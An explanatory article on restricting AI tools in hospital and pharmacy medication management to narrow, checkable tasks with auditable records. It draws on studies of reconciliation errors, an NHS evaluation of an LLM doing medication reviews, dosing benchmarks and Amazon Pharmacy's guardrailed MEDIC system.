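# Limiting AI to Checkable Tasks and Keeping Its Outputs Auditable in Medication Management

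## How medicines are prescribed and checked, and what the two conditions mean

Medication management covers prescribing, dispensing, giving, reviewing and stopping a patient's medicines. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists share the work, and at most steps somebody copies a list, compares two lists or checks an order. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now do some of this copying and checking. They convert a prescriber's directions into standard form, pull the names of medicines out of clinical notes, flag orders that look wrong and, in a Utah pilot, renew prescriptions without a clinician.

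Proposals for using AI tools safely often include two conditions. The tool should have a bounded task, which is narrow enough for someone to check the result. Its output should also be auditable, which means it leaves enough of a record for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. Both conditions depend on how the work is done without AI and where it goes wrong.

### One patient's stay in hospital

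In *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process*, Hermann, Amann and colleagues (2026) followed 215 patients through seven wards of the university hospital in Munich. They counted unintended discrepancies at each stage of the medication process. A discrepancy is a difference between two medication lists, and some are intended, as when a surgeon pauses a blood thinner.

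On admission, someone has to find out what medicines she takes at home. On three wards, all surgical or urological, a pharmacist took this history and suggested what to order, and a doctor checked the suggestion and prescribed. On the other wards, ward staff took the history. Admission produced 206 of the study's 449 unintended discrepancies, more than any other stage, and 58% of the 206 were omissions, in which the hospital failed to order a medicine the patient took at home. She takes ten medicines, and patients on ten or more had about four times the odds of an admission discrepancy that patients on fewer than five had. The odds were 87% lower when a pharmacist took the history than when ward staff did, but the analysis did not adjust for the ward, so part of that gap may reflect the kind of patient each ward treats.

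In many hospitals a pharmacist also checks orders for wrong doses and dangerous combinations. Pharmacists at Singapore's National University Health System (NUHS), a group of public hospitals and clinics, spend about 310 hours a week verifying inpatient orders, according to NUHS (2026).

Suppose she then needs intensive care. In Munich the intensive care units use a different prescribing system with no electronic link to the wards, so staff transcribe her medicines by hand. Hermann and colleagues found 45 unintended discrepancies in 72 moves into or out of intensive care, compared with four in 92 moves between ordinary wards on a shared system. Intensive care patients take more medicines, but the researchers doubt that this alone explains such a large difference.

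Back on the ward, nurses put her tablets into a personal dispenser. The usual mistakes at this point were a wrong single dose or a wrongly split tablet. The tablets are no longer in their labelled packaging, and usually nobody checks them again before she takes them. When she goes home, a doctor writes a discharge letter, which her general practitioner (GP) will use to prescribe her medicines.

| Stage | What the researchers compared | Patients with at least one unintended discrepancy |
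|---|---|---|
| Admission | Medicines taken at home and the hospital's order | 92 of 197 (46.7%) |
| Transfer | Orders on the old ward and the new one | 23 of 77 (29.9%) |
| Dispensing | The order and the tablets in the dispenser | 51 of 215 (23.7%) |
| Discharge | The last day's order and the discharge letter | 60 of 176 (34.1%) |

Medication mistakes made at hospital admission can persist after the patient goes home. Hermann and colleagues write in their abstract that half of the admission discrepancies were still in the discharge letters, but in their results that half of the discrepancies in the letters dated from admission. These are different claims, though both describe discrepancies that lasted from admission to discharge. *REAMINAS*, a study of emergency admissions, also found that discrepancies persisted, including those involving high-risk drugs, and its researchers warn that GPs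 may copy the mistakes into long-term treatment plans.

### The three tasks of reconciliation

Medication reconciliation is the main defence against these mistakes. It means compiling an accurate list of what a patient takes, comparing it with the current medication orders, and resolving the differences. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) divides it into roughly these three tasks.

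The first step is to build the best possible medication history, a list of the medicines the patient actually takes, drawn from several sources. Pharmacy Times' *Medication Reconciliation* (2026) describes the usual method. A pharmacist or trained technician interviews the patient with open questions, confirms the answers against another source, such as pharmacy records or the pill bottles, and notes the name, strength, route, frequency and reason for each medicine. Patches, inhalers, injections and eye drops are the easiest to miss. The care taken greatly affects how complete the list is. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, a study of 65 patients, reports that physicians had recorded 189 medicines and a pharmacist found 334.

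Finding discrepancies then means comparing the history with the new orders line by line. To resolve each one, someone must find out whether the prescriber intended it, then restart the medicine, correct the dose or leave the order alone, and tell whoever treats the patient next. Of the 155 discrepancies among those 65 patients, 112 were unintended. The other 43 had a sound clinical reason that nobody had written down, so comparing the two lists could not have distinguished them from mistakes.

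Reconciliation is routine, but how much it helps patients is less certain. Pharmacy Times cites best-case figures of a fall in discrepancies from as high as 70% to as low as 15%, and up to 50% fewer readmissions within 30 days. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues cite reviews that disagree about the effect of reconciliation on readmissions, and a Cochrane systematic review of trials that rated the certainty of the evidence for it as very low.

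### How common errors are

Published rates range from a few per cent of patients to most of them, largely because researchers count different things. Hermann and colleagues define a medication error broadly, as a departure from the best possible medication process that causes, or could cause, preventable harm. This includes near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they reach the patient. An unintended discrepancy is narrower, because it requires a difference from the medication the prescriber intended.

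The best-known figure for England is about 237 million medication errors a year, some 66 million of them clinically significant. This is a count of errors, not of injured patients. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* repeats the figure without defining an error.

Earlier studies cited by Hermann and colleagues found at least one medication discrepancy at hospital admission in 29% to 54% of patients. In *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found unintended discrepancies in 35% of critically ill older adults at admission, 20% at transfer and 49% at discharge. Omissions made up 96% of these discrepancies. Pharmacy Times gives "up to 67%" at admission, which is the top of a range.

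Whether discrepancies are counted per patient or per medicine matters as much as how they are defined. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, which compares the lists of patients, GPs and pharmacies, concludes that in primary care 70–80% of patients have a discrepancy, but only 20–40% of medicines do. If each of a patient's ten medicines had an independent 5% chance of a wrong entry, the chance of at least one wrong entry would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Similarly, in the Munich dispensing figures, 24% of patients had a discrepancy, but the 90 discrepancies amount to about 3% of the 2,866 medicines dispensed. A vendor who reports accuracy per medicine and a hospital that counts patients can therefore seem to disagree about the same system.

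A discrepancy does not necessarily harm the patient. Two pharmacists in Munich rated about a third of the discrepancies as potentially severe. They linked 37 of the 206 discrepancies at admission to a change in the patient's condition, such as high blood pressure after a missed blood-pressure drug. However, a retrospective study cannot prove that the omission caused the change.

### Three kinds of software

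The oldest software in this field follows fixed rules. A programmer or pharmacist writes each rule in advance (if the daily dose exceeds this limit, show a warning), and the same input always gives the same result. Most interaction and dose alerts work this way. They are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts or recommendations. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a child with a kidney disorder whose prescription for potassium chloride triggered a high-severity dose alert. The dose exceeded the standard limit but was right for this child, who was losing potassium in the urine. The software had no access to the specialist's plan. Clinicians override many such alerts, but they also sometimes wrongly take the absence of an alert as proof that a prescription is safe. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output,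 or lack of output, without enough checking.

Extraction models find medicines in free text after training on notes in which people have marked the relevant words. If a note says "restarted metoprolol 50 mg twice daily", such a model labels the drug, the dose and the frequency. A more capable one also links the dose to the right drug, and a few can identify "restarted" as a change. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 94 studies of AI for reconciliation. Of the 72 that used free text, 57 labelled details such as dose and frequency, 28 linked details to drugs and nine identified changes. Only two of the 94 compared lists to find discrepancies, and none tried to resolve them. All but one tested models on existing data rather than with working clinicians. Extraction models miss some items and mislabel others, but each label is attached to particular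 words in the note, so a reader can check the label against them.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that produces text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusts those probabilities to fit patterns in a large body of writing. A sentence that resembles sound medical writing can therefore be probable whether or not it is true of the patient in question, and its grammar and tone do not reveal the mistake. Diyaben Patel, a clinical pharmacist in Indiana, says in a Drug Topics *Q&A* (2026) that pharmacists need to understand how an LLM can produce "a fluent, confident, wrong answer". Developers can give the model passages from a vetted drug reference before it answers, which she says reduces invented statements but does not eliminate them.

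The answers can vary because the software usually picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. If a badly written note leads the model to give "once daily" a probability of 0.9 and "twice daily" 0.1, then over many runs on that note, about one answer in ten would be "twice daily". Developers can remove most of this variation by making the software always pick the most likely word, but if that word is wrong, the system will be wrong every time. A new version of the model, or a small change in the wording of the request, can also change the answer.

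### What hospitals and pharmacies use in 2026

Use of AI in US hospitals has grown fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was drafting clinical notes from recordings of visits. Some 54% used AI for clinical decision support, 41% to recommend treatments and 34% to write discharge summaries. None of the 16 uses in the survey was medication reconciliation or order verification, so it provides very little information about how often hospitals use AI to check prescriptions.

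The established uses of AI in pharmacies are clerical. Timothy Aungst, a professor of pharmacy practice, says in Drug Topics' *FAQ* (2026) that AI is most mature in data entry, prescription management and similar daily operations, and that nothing close to an "AI pharmacist" exists. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, for example, have launched AI for prior authorization (the insurer's approval of a drug before it will pay) but are still considering it for reconciliation and order verification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The question driving Mount Sinai's pharmacy AI strategy*. Many pharmacists also try chatbots on their own. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East* cites surveys in which 70.6% of pharmacists in Egypt had used ChatGPT and 78.3% in Saudi Arabia had used some AI tool at work at least once, though this is far from routine use by a pharmacy.

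In Singapore, NUHS introduced four tools in July 2026 to compare medication lists at admission and at discharge, select patients for counselling, and check orders. NUHS+ (2026) describes a case in which the order-checking tool flagged a prescription of metoclopramide with olanzapine, which both block dopamine. Pharmacists still make the final decision. NUHS reports accuracy of over 88% and 90% for the two list-comparing tools and over 95% for order checking, but its announcement doesn't include the number of cases or how they were scored. It also reports 100% accuracy in flagging patients who need counselling in person. A tool that flagged every patient would achieve the same result, so the figure means little without the number of patients flagged needlessly.

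### Bounded tasks and auditable outputs

A bounded task has stated inputs, a limited set of permitted outputs, a way to check the result, and a rule for when the system must stop. One example is turning a prescription direction into five fields. Given "take one tablet by mouth once daily", the system should return an action (take), an amount (one), a form (tablet), a route (by mouth) and a frequency (once daily). Each field has a short list of permitted values, and anyone who can see the direction can check the result in seconds. If the direction is "take as directed", there is no frequency to extract, and the system should pass the case to a person, which is called abstention.

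Reviewing a patient's medicines is a more open-ended task. *Pharmacist Intervention in Portuguese Older Adult Care* defines a medication review as a structured evaluation that aims to find and solve drug-related problems, meaning any feature of the treatment that harms or could harm the patient. Reconciliation comes first because the review needs an accurate list of medicines. The relevant facts might include kidney function, a recent fall, or how much the patient minds taking tablets, and the advice might be almost anything. Two good pharmacists could read the same chart and disagree, and there is no reference answer to settle the disagreement.

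An output is auditable if someone who was not there can later reconstruct its sources, the system version, the checks and the human decision. For the five fields, that means keeping the original direction, the model version, the fields it returned, the result of each automatic check, and the name of the person who accepted or changed the fields.

Each condition is weak without the other. Suppose a pharmacy uses a narrow, well-tested tool that keeps no record, and a label tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day. An investigator cannot establish whether the model misread the direction, a check failed or a technician changed a correct field, and so cannot tell what to repair or which other patients to call. Now suppose an LLM reviews a frail man's medicines and advises stopping one, and the hospital keeps the full exchange and the doctor's approval. The investigator can show who did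 what but may still be unable to tell whether the advice was right. Hundreds of such records might reveal a kind of advice that doctors keep rejecting, but too late to help this man.

A check also depends on the accuracy of what it compares against. Five fields can all match a direction that the doctor got wrong. A medication history may have no reliable source to check against. Hermann and colleagues, for example, excluded patients whose medicines at home remained unclear after a search of all the records. In reconciliation, copying a medicine out of a note and comparing two lists come close to bounded tasks, but deciding what the patient really takes, and what to do about a difference, often does not.

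## Choosing which task to give the AI

A hospital has to decide what an AI tool is for before it can limit or audit the tool. Research on automation offers a way to sort medication tasks. A study of British patient records provides evidence of how an LLM performs on a full medication review, one of the most open-ended of these tasks.

### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The level of automation at each stage can be low or high. At the decision stage, for example, a system might list possible drugs (low) or make a single recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects (high).

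| Stage | Medication tasks |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Turning prescription directions into fields; extracting medicines from notes |
| Analysing information | Comparing two medication lists; flagging an interaction or an unusual dose |
| Selecting a decision | Proposing which drug to stop, start or change |
| Acting | Renewing a prescription; changing an order |

Tabja Bortesi and colleagues place the three tasks of reconciliation in the first three stages, in that order. A single product can cover several stages. An order-checking tool analyses information when it shows a drug interaction, and it also helps to select a decision if it proposes a replacement drug.

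*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes how a designer would use the framework. She picks a level of automation for one stage and considers how it would affect the mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills of the people who work with it. If the effects are too harmful, she changes the level and reassesses. Once they are acceptable, she considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. For instance, a tool that proposes every dose might save a pharmacist effort but leave her less practised at noticing a wrong one.

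The four-stage framework is more useful for sorting tasks than for predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another human factors researcher that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* sorts clinical tasks differently, into those AI can do alone, those in which people review its suggestions, and those people should keep because automating them is undesirable or infeasible. The four stages have the advantage of showing where an error arose, for example when a system reads a record correctly but chooses the wrong treatment.

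### What makes a task suitable

A task is more suitable for an AI tool if it has a reference answer and few possible outputs, if checking the result is quicker than redoing the work, and if errors are visible and someone can undo the result.

A medication review, unlike a prescription direction, has no ready reference answer. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, looked for one in the coded records of patients in north-west England. They compared past reviews coded as finding a problem with those coded as finding none. If the codes were reliable, medicines should have changed more often after reviews coded as finding a problem, but 30.8% of medicines changed within three months in one group and 30.2% in the other.

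Whether an AI tool saves time depends on how often it is wrong and how long its answers take to check. Suppose a task takes *r* minutes by hand, checking an answer takes *c* minutes, and a share *p* of answers must be redone from scratch. The average time with the tool is *c* + *pr*, so it saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*r*. Looking up a fact in a record can easily meet this condition. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an LLM answered 1,664 questions about individual patients and an automated grader marked 78 answers wrong, which makes *p* about 5%. The tool would then save time if checking an answer took less than 95% as long as finding it by hand. If half the answers need redoing, checking has to take less than half as long, which is difficult when the checker must read the whole record.

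If a task has a short list of permitted outputs, software can reject anything that is not on the list. A person can catch the remaining errors if they are visible. For example, a reviewer can check a strength that the tool copied wrongly against the original note, but nothing in the output shows that a medicine was left out. Mistakes are also easier to undo in some tasks than in others, since a pharmacist can dismiss a wrong flag in seconds but cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed.

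Transcribing directions meets all five conditions if a person approves the result before the patient gets the medicine. Interaction alerts meet most of them, although users can't tell when an alert is missing. A full medication review meets almost none of them.

Even a task that meets the conditions may be unsuitable for an LLM. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 questions about over-the-counter paracetamol and ibuprofen, many of them from Reddit. The permitted answers were yes, no and ambiguous, and two people who independently applied the product labels' dosing limits agreed on 222 of the 230. Eight LLMs scored between 44.8% and 62.2%. Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. The LLMs approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibited. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The total was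 within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit.

Giving the models the dosing facts raised their accuracy but could make them overlook missing information. An ordinary program can apply the dosing limits without error once it has the product, the doses and the times. The LLM might still be useful for the first-stage task of extracting those details from the question.

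### A full medication review on NHS records

Normand and colleagues tested an LLM on a task at the opposite extreme, giving it one patient's coded health record at a time and asking it to find every medication problem that needed action and say what to do. The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had no access to drug references or guidelines, and the records contained no free-text notes.

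The researchers drew 300 patients from records covering 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They chose 100 because their prescriptions had broken a known safety rule, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another 100 had no such prescriptions but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their GP. The last 100 were a simpler group, half of whom the system had flagged. The researchers removed 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. One clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged the system's output for each patient, using the same record.

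| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a problem, and the system flagged one | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| Of these, every problem named correctly | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| Of these, correct intervention as well | 71 of 121 | 58.7% |
| Had no problem, and the system flagged none | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |
| Whole output correct | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

In the other 85 patients with a problem, the system named some problems correctly but not all. In 57, it mixed real problems with false ones, and in 28 it named only real problems but missed at least one other. Among patients for whom it had named every problem, its proposed intervention was partly correct in 46 and wrong in four.

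The overall figure of 46.9% includes 59 patients who needed no action. Of the 206 who did need action, 71 (about a third) got a fully correct output. Performance was also worse for patients on more medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave credit for partly correct outputs, the average was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, whose reviews take clinicians longest.

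### Why the reviews went wrong

The researchers found 178 failures and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without first checking whether the patient was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Recommended another blood-pressure drug for a frail 82-year-old at risk of falls |
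| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treated two tablet strengths that made up one dose as a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Stated that a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

One patient was an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, coronary heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The system flagged all four as missing and recommended restarting them. That might suit a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate end-of-life planning.

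Another patient, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, had a record that showed high blood sugar and a glucose sensor but no insulin. The system recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, so she must already have been receiving it. The clinician concluded that a hospital was supplying it, probably through a pump, and that her GP's medication list did not include it. The system had read the list correctly but treated it as a complete account of what she took.

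Instructions did not reliably prevent these mistakes. The prompt told the model to consider whether a patient was near the end of life and explained that doctors often combine tablet strengths to reach a dose. The system still flagged a woman's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as duplicates and advised stopping the smaller one. Together, the two tablets made up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides.

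Some of the overconfidence came from how the researchers set the task. The prompt asked for specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem", and ruled out referring a patient to a specialist without saying what needed to happen. The researchers wanted to avoid a system that only told people to seek medical advice, and they acknowledge that this design may have contributed to the failures. The model also could not request more information and had no rule for passing uncertain cases to a person.

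A clinician also rated the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. The ratings were no harm for 48.3%, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm for 7.5%. One failure was potentially severe: the system recommended stopping verapamil immediately without establishing that the patient was taking it to control her heart rate. None was likely to cause death. These percentages fit a total of 147 ratings better than 178, so the clinician may have given one rating per patient instead of one per failure. The researchers warn that changes to long-term medicines may be inherently less dangerous than emergency decisions, so the low ratings may be weak evidence that the system is safe.

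### Repeated runs and the clinician's judgement

The system's output often changed when the researchers ran it ten times on each patient's record. A second LLM scored each output from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings. A patient's best and worst scores differed by 0.55 on average, and only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores. The second LLM's scoring varied much less, so most of the variation came from the system's outputs.

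The decision to flag a patient was more stable than the content of the review, but only for patients the system had flagged the first time. It flagged those patients again in 96.4% of later runs. Patients it had not flagged the first time stayed unflagged in only 62.9% of later runs, so running the tool again on one of them would have produced a warning more than a third of the time.

These reruns also help check for anchoring, since the clinician could see the system's output while judging each patient and may have been influenced by it. If the clinician had judged independently, later runs should have agreed with those judgements about as often as the first run did. The researchers estimated that a rerun would correctly flag 206 × 0.964 = 198.6 patients and correctly pass 71 × 0.629 = 44.7, agreeing with the clinician on 87.8% of the 277. The run that the clinician saw agreed on 95.7%.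 The researchers treat the 7.9-percentage-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

That calculation probably makes the difference too small. The 62.9% applies to patients whom the system passed the first time, but it had passed only 59 of the 71. A rerun would pass very few of the other 12. With this correction, the expected number is 59 × 0.629 + 12 × 0.036 = 37.5, agreement falls to 85.2%, and the difference rises to 10.4 points.

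Anchoring matters most for the 100% detection rate. That rate means that whenever the system raised no flag, a clinician who could see its output also found no problem that needed action. Any problem that both missed would not appear in the results. A second clinician working without the output might have found such problems, but the researchers had limited time, and only people who already had access to the data could take part.

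### Would a narrower tool have done better?

Connecting the model to a drug database would have prevented few of the failures. Only 25 of the 178 were factual errors, so 153 would remain even if the model had every fact right. Of the 25, five were invented claims about what a medicine contained, which a database could correct. Another 11 were wrong thresholds, which the model would need a set of guidelines to correct. The other nine were gaps in pharmacology, such as treating a cream as though it were a tablet.

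Limiting the tool to flagging would have prevented more failures. Such a tool works at the analysis stage and leaves the decision to a person, so it cannot recommend stopping amitriptyline overnight. This limit would have prevented the 23 failures with unsafe steps and 42 of the 51 failures from overconfidence, in which the system recommended an action before anyone had gathered the necessary information. That is 65 of the 178 failures, or 37%. It might also have prevented some of the 49 guideline failures, but a system that mistakes two strengths of ramipril for a duplicate would still raise a needless flag.

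The limit also moves work to the clinician. If the tool flags a problem without giving a reason, someone has to review the whole record to find it. Reasons give the clinician something to check, but they may be wrong or incomplete, as they were for 85 of the 206 patients.

Asking about one problem at a time may help more than removing the advice. The researchers looked separately at eight of the safety rules they had used to select patients. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed that the rule had identified a real problem. The LLM named that problem in 43 of them and proposed a correct intervention in 40, or 77%. The equivalent figure for the full review was 71 of 206, or 34%. This comparison overstates the advantage of the narrow task, because the problems were well known and the rest of the output was not scored. It still suggests that the same model is much more dependable on a single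 defined problem than on finding everything that might be wrong with a patient's medicines.

### How many flags would be right

Even a flagging tool that finds every problem can create a lot of needless work. Suppose 10% of patients have a problem, and the tool performs as it did in the study, with 100% sensitivity (the share of patients with a problem that it flags) and 83.1% specificity (the share without one that it doesn't flag). Among 1,000 patients, it would flag all 100 with a problem and 152 of the 900 without one, so about 40% of its flags would be correct. The specificity comes from only 71 patients, and across its 95% confidence interval, the share of correct flags would range from 29% to 53%.

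Normand and colleagues give a much better figure for the general population, with 90.2% of flags correct. They based it on the 95 patients who remained in the simpler group, weighted by how often the system flags people in general. They estimated that 41.5% of patients have a problem, four times the share in the example above, and that specificity is 92.3%. Both differences affect the share of correct flags.

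| Patients with a problem | Specificity 83.1% | Specificity 92.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 59% |
| 41.5% | 81% | 90% |

The estimate of 41.5% depends on one clinician's view of what needs action, and anchoring may have raised it. The system also flagged 46.3% of people. If that rate held for all 2.1 million adults in the records, about 980,000 would have a flag, and the local health service would be unable to deal with the flags even if most of them were right.

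The flag is even less useful for prioritizing complicated patients. The study had 182 patients outside the simpler group, and subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that the system flagged 167 of them, or 92%. A pharmacist who already planned to review these patients would learn very little from the flag. By contrast, the eight fixed safety rules together pick out about 0.14% of patients at any one time, few enough for a pharmacist to review.

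### The case for broader tools

Limiting the task also has a drawback, because a tool that checks for a few defined problems will miss everything else. The NHS study shows this too. The clinician disagreed with the fixed rules in 22 of 73 patients, but found some other problem in 20 of those 22. One patient was taking several drugs whose combined anticholinergic effects (which include confusion and constipation) were worrying. A rule that checks pairs of drugs would not detect this. Other patients were near the end of their lives and taking statins that could no longer help them much. Finding such problems requires considering the whole patient. The LLM also missed these problems, so they support a broad review but not necessarily the use of this system.

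Supporters of broader tools can also argue that better models would improve results. In the NHS study, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.459 on the automated scale, compared with 0.334 for the 20-billion-parameter version. The secure computing environment could not run the largest models available, so the study did not test them.

The best models already compare well with pharmacists on exam questions. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark RxBench from pharmacist training textbooks and tested 18 models on it. They also gave 100 of its questions to 27 hospital pharmacists as a two-hour closed-book exam.

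| Question type | Pharmacists, average by rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct option (51 questions) | 83–90% | 94% |
| Several correct options (10 questions) | 20–23% | 80% |
| Short answer (39 questions), score from 0 to 1 | 0.25–0.32 | 0.43 |

The comparison has weaknesses. Pharmacists at work can look things up, and ten questions are too few to show much. Picking the best of 18 models also favours the models. Grok-4 scored 94% on the 51 single-answer questions in the pharmacists' exam but 86% on the full set of 1,150. Yang and colleagues say that textbook cases may not capture the complexity of real practice.

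The low short-answer scores of both the models and the pharmacists are more relevant to choosing a task. Each question asked the model or pharmacist to find the error in a prescription and suggest a correction, and naming the wrong type of error scored zero. As in the NHS study, performance fell when the answer had to include both what was wrong and what to do about it. The pharmacists' low scores may also mean that the reference answers left out reasonable alternatives, which is another difficulty with open-ended tasks.

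Other tests are less favourable to LLMs. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,443 simulated consultations, each with a choice of three drugs. One was unrelated to the complaint, one treated it but was unsafe for the patient, and one treated it safely. The best model chose correctly in 59% of cases where a medical condition made the drug unsafe and 38% where another drug did. Models averaged 28% on the drug interaction cases, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because the unsafe drug is the usual treatment for the complaint, so a model that overlooks the interaction tends to choose it. The models were older ones, and an LLM generated the consultations. *PRISMA* (2026) summarises wider research showing that LLMs can perform comparably to pharmacists on some tasks, "especially in well-delimited scenarios". It also cites a review of 89 studies of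 LLMs in patient care, which found incorrect outputs in 87.6% of the studies.

Results from 2026 do not settle whether stronger models can do a full review. *RxEval* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which a model must choose the drug, dose and route at a given point in a hospital stay, but it is a benchmark, not a trial in practice. The Finnish study used real records, but it asked narrow questions and its best model was Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. In the over-the-counter dosing test, the newest model, GPT-5.6-terra, was right less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (54.8% against 62.2%). However, it was safer in that it approved fewer prohibited doses (14.9% against 22.8%) and recognised more of the ambiguous questions. It also called many clear questions ambiguous, which in a pharmacy would mean passing more cases to a person. Its answers to repeated questions matched 93.6% of the time,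 so running it several times would expose few of its mistakes.

The best argument for broader tools is that many patients get no review. Normand and colleagues note that targeted reviews reduce harm from medicines and that the NHS lacks the staff to meet its targets for them. For a patient who would otherwise go unreviewed, an imperfect warning might be better than none. Normand and colleagues also cite a trial in 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits, in which an LLM acted as a safety net within the patient record. Clinicians who had it made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The researchers detected no harm from its advice, although patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

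The Nairobi tool covered far more than one defined problem, and it seems to have helped. But each patient was already with a clinician, who could ask a question or ignore the advice on the spot. If a tool searched the records of NHS patients who were not due to see anyone, a pharmacist or doctor would need to follow up each flag, and the reviews are not happening because those staff are in short supply.

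## Limiting what the system may output: the case of prescription directions

Once a hospital or pharmacy has chosen a narrow task, the developer still has to decide what the system may output and when it must stop. One detailed example is MEDIC (medication direction copilot), a system at the US online pharmacy Amazon Pharmacy that turns a prescriber's directions into standard wording that a patient can follow. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. MEDIC is an early example, with a model that is small by current standards, and they compared it with LLMs from 2023 or before.

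Prescribers' directions often contain abbreviations, jargon and typing errors. A pharmacy technician retypes each direction in plain, standard English, and a pharmacist checks it and returns it if there is a mistake. Each return counts as a near miss. Some directions are merely confusing, such as "500 mg before procedure", which omits the number of tablets to take. A technician who types "once daily" instead of "once weekly" for methotrexate, however, can cause an overdose that leads to a fatal shortage of blood cells.

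A general-purpose LLM can make the same mistake. Mohsen Bayati, a Stanford professor who worked on MEDIC, explains in the university's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* that training barely penalises a model for changing a weekly dose to a daily one. When the researchers first tried standard LLMs on Amazon's prescriptions, the models made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used.

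### From the prescriber's text to a suggestion

MEDIC works in three stages. Pais and colleagues give "take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain" as one example of a direction, which a prescriber might type as "1 tab po qd for pain".

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Prescriber's text | 1 tab po qd for pain |
| Rules normalise the text | one tablet by mouth once daily for pain |
| A small model labels the parts | Dose: one tablet. Route: by mouth. Frequency: once daily. Auxiliary information: for pain |
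| Rules assemble the direction | Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain |

In the first stage, hundreds of rules written with pharmacists' help expand abbreviations and tidy the text. In the second, a model called DistilBERT finds the verb, dose, route, frequency and any auxiliary information, such as the reason for the medicine or a maximum dose. The model is supposed to copy what the prescriber wrote even if it is wrong, because the third stage handles errors. In that stage, software looks the drug up in a catalogue. If the prescriber left out the verb, the software adds the one listed for that drug, such as "take". It then puts the parts in a fixed order.

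Pais and colleagues call DistilBERT a first-generation LLM, but here it works as an extraction model. It might label a word wrongly, but it cannot add a bedtime dose that is not in the directions.

Pharmacy specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions to train the model. The researchers then made 10,000 artificial training directions by taking sentence patterns from the real ones and filling the gaps with random verbs, doses and frequencies. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 items, but the researchers built these test directions in the same way as the training ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar wording. Adding the artificial directions to the training data did improve the model, which scored above 0.99, compared with about 0.70 on the same scale for a version trained only on the real directions.

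### The five guardrails

A guardrail is a fixed rule outside the model that blocks any output that fails a stated check. MEDIC has five guardrails. If an output fails any of them, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician types the direction herself.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the drug catalogue | The extracted verb is "apply", but the drug is a tablet and the catalogue has "take" |
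| A part has more than one value | "Take one tablet by mouth in the morning and two tablets before bedtime" |
| There is a dose but no verb | "One tablet by mouth once daily", if the drug needs a verb and the catalogue has none to add |
| There is no frequency | "Take one tablet by mouth" |
| The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose | "Take by mouth once daily" |

The first guardrail treats any conflict as a sign that the model has misread the text. It stops the whole suggestion instead of just replacing the verb, because the model may have got other parts wrong too. The second guardrail exists because the researchers trained MEDIC on directions with a single value for each part. These make up over 98% of Amazon Pharmacy's directions, but the more complicated ones carry a higher risk of error.

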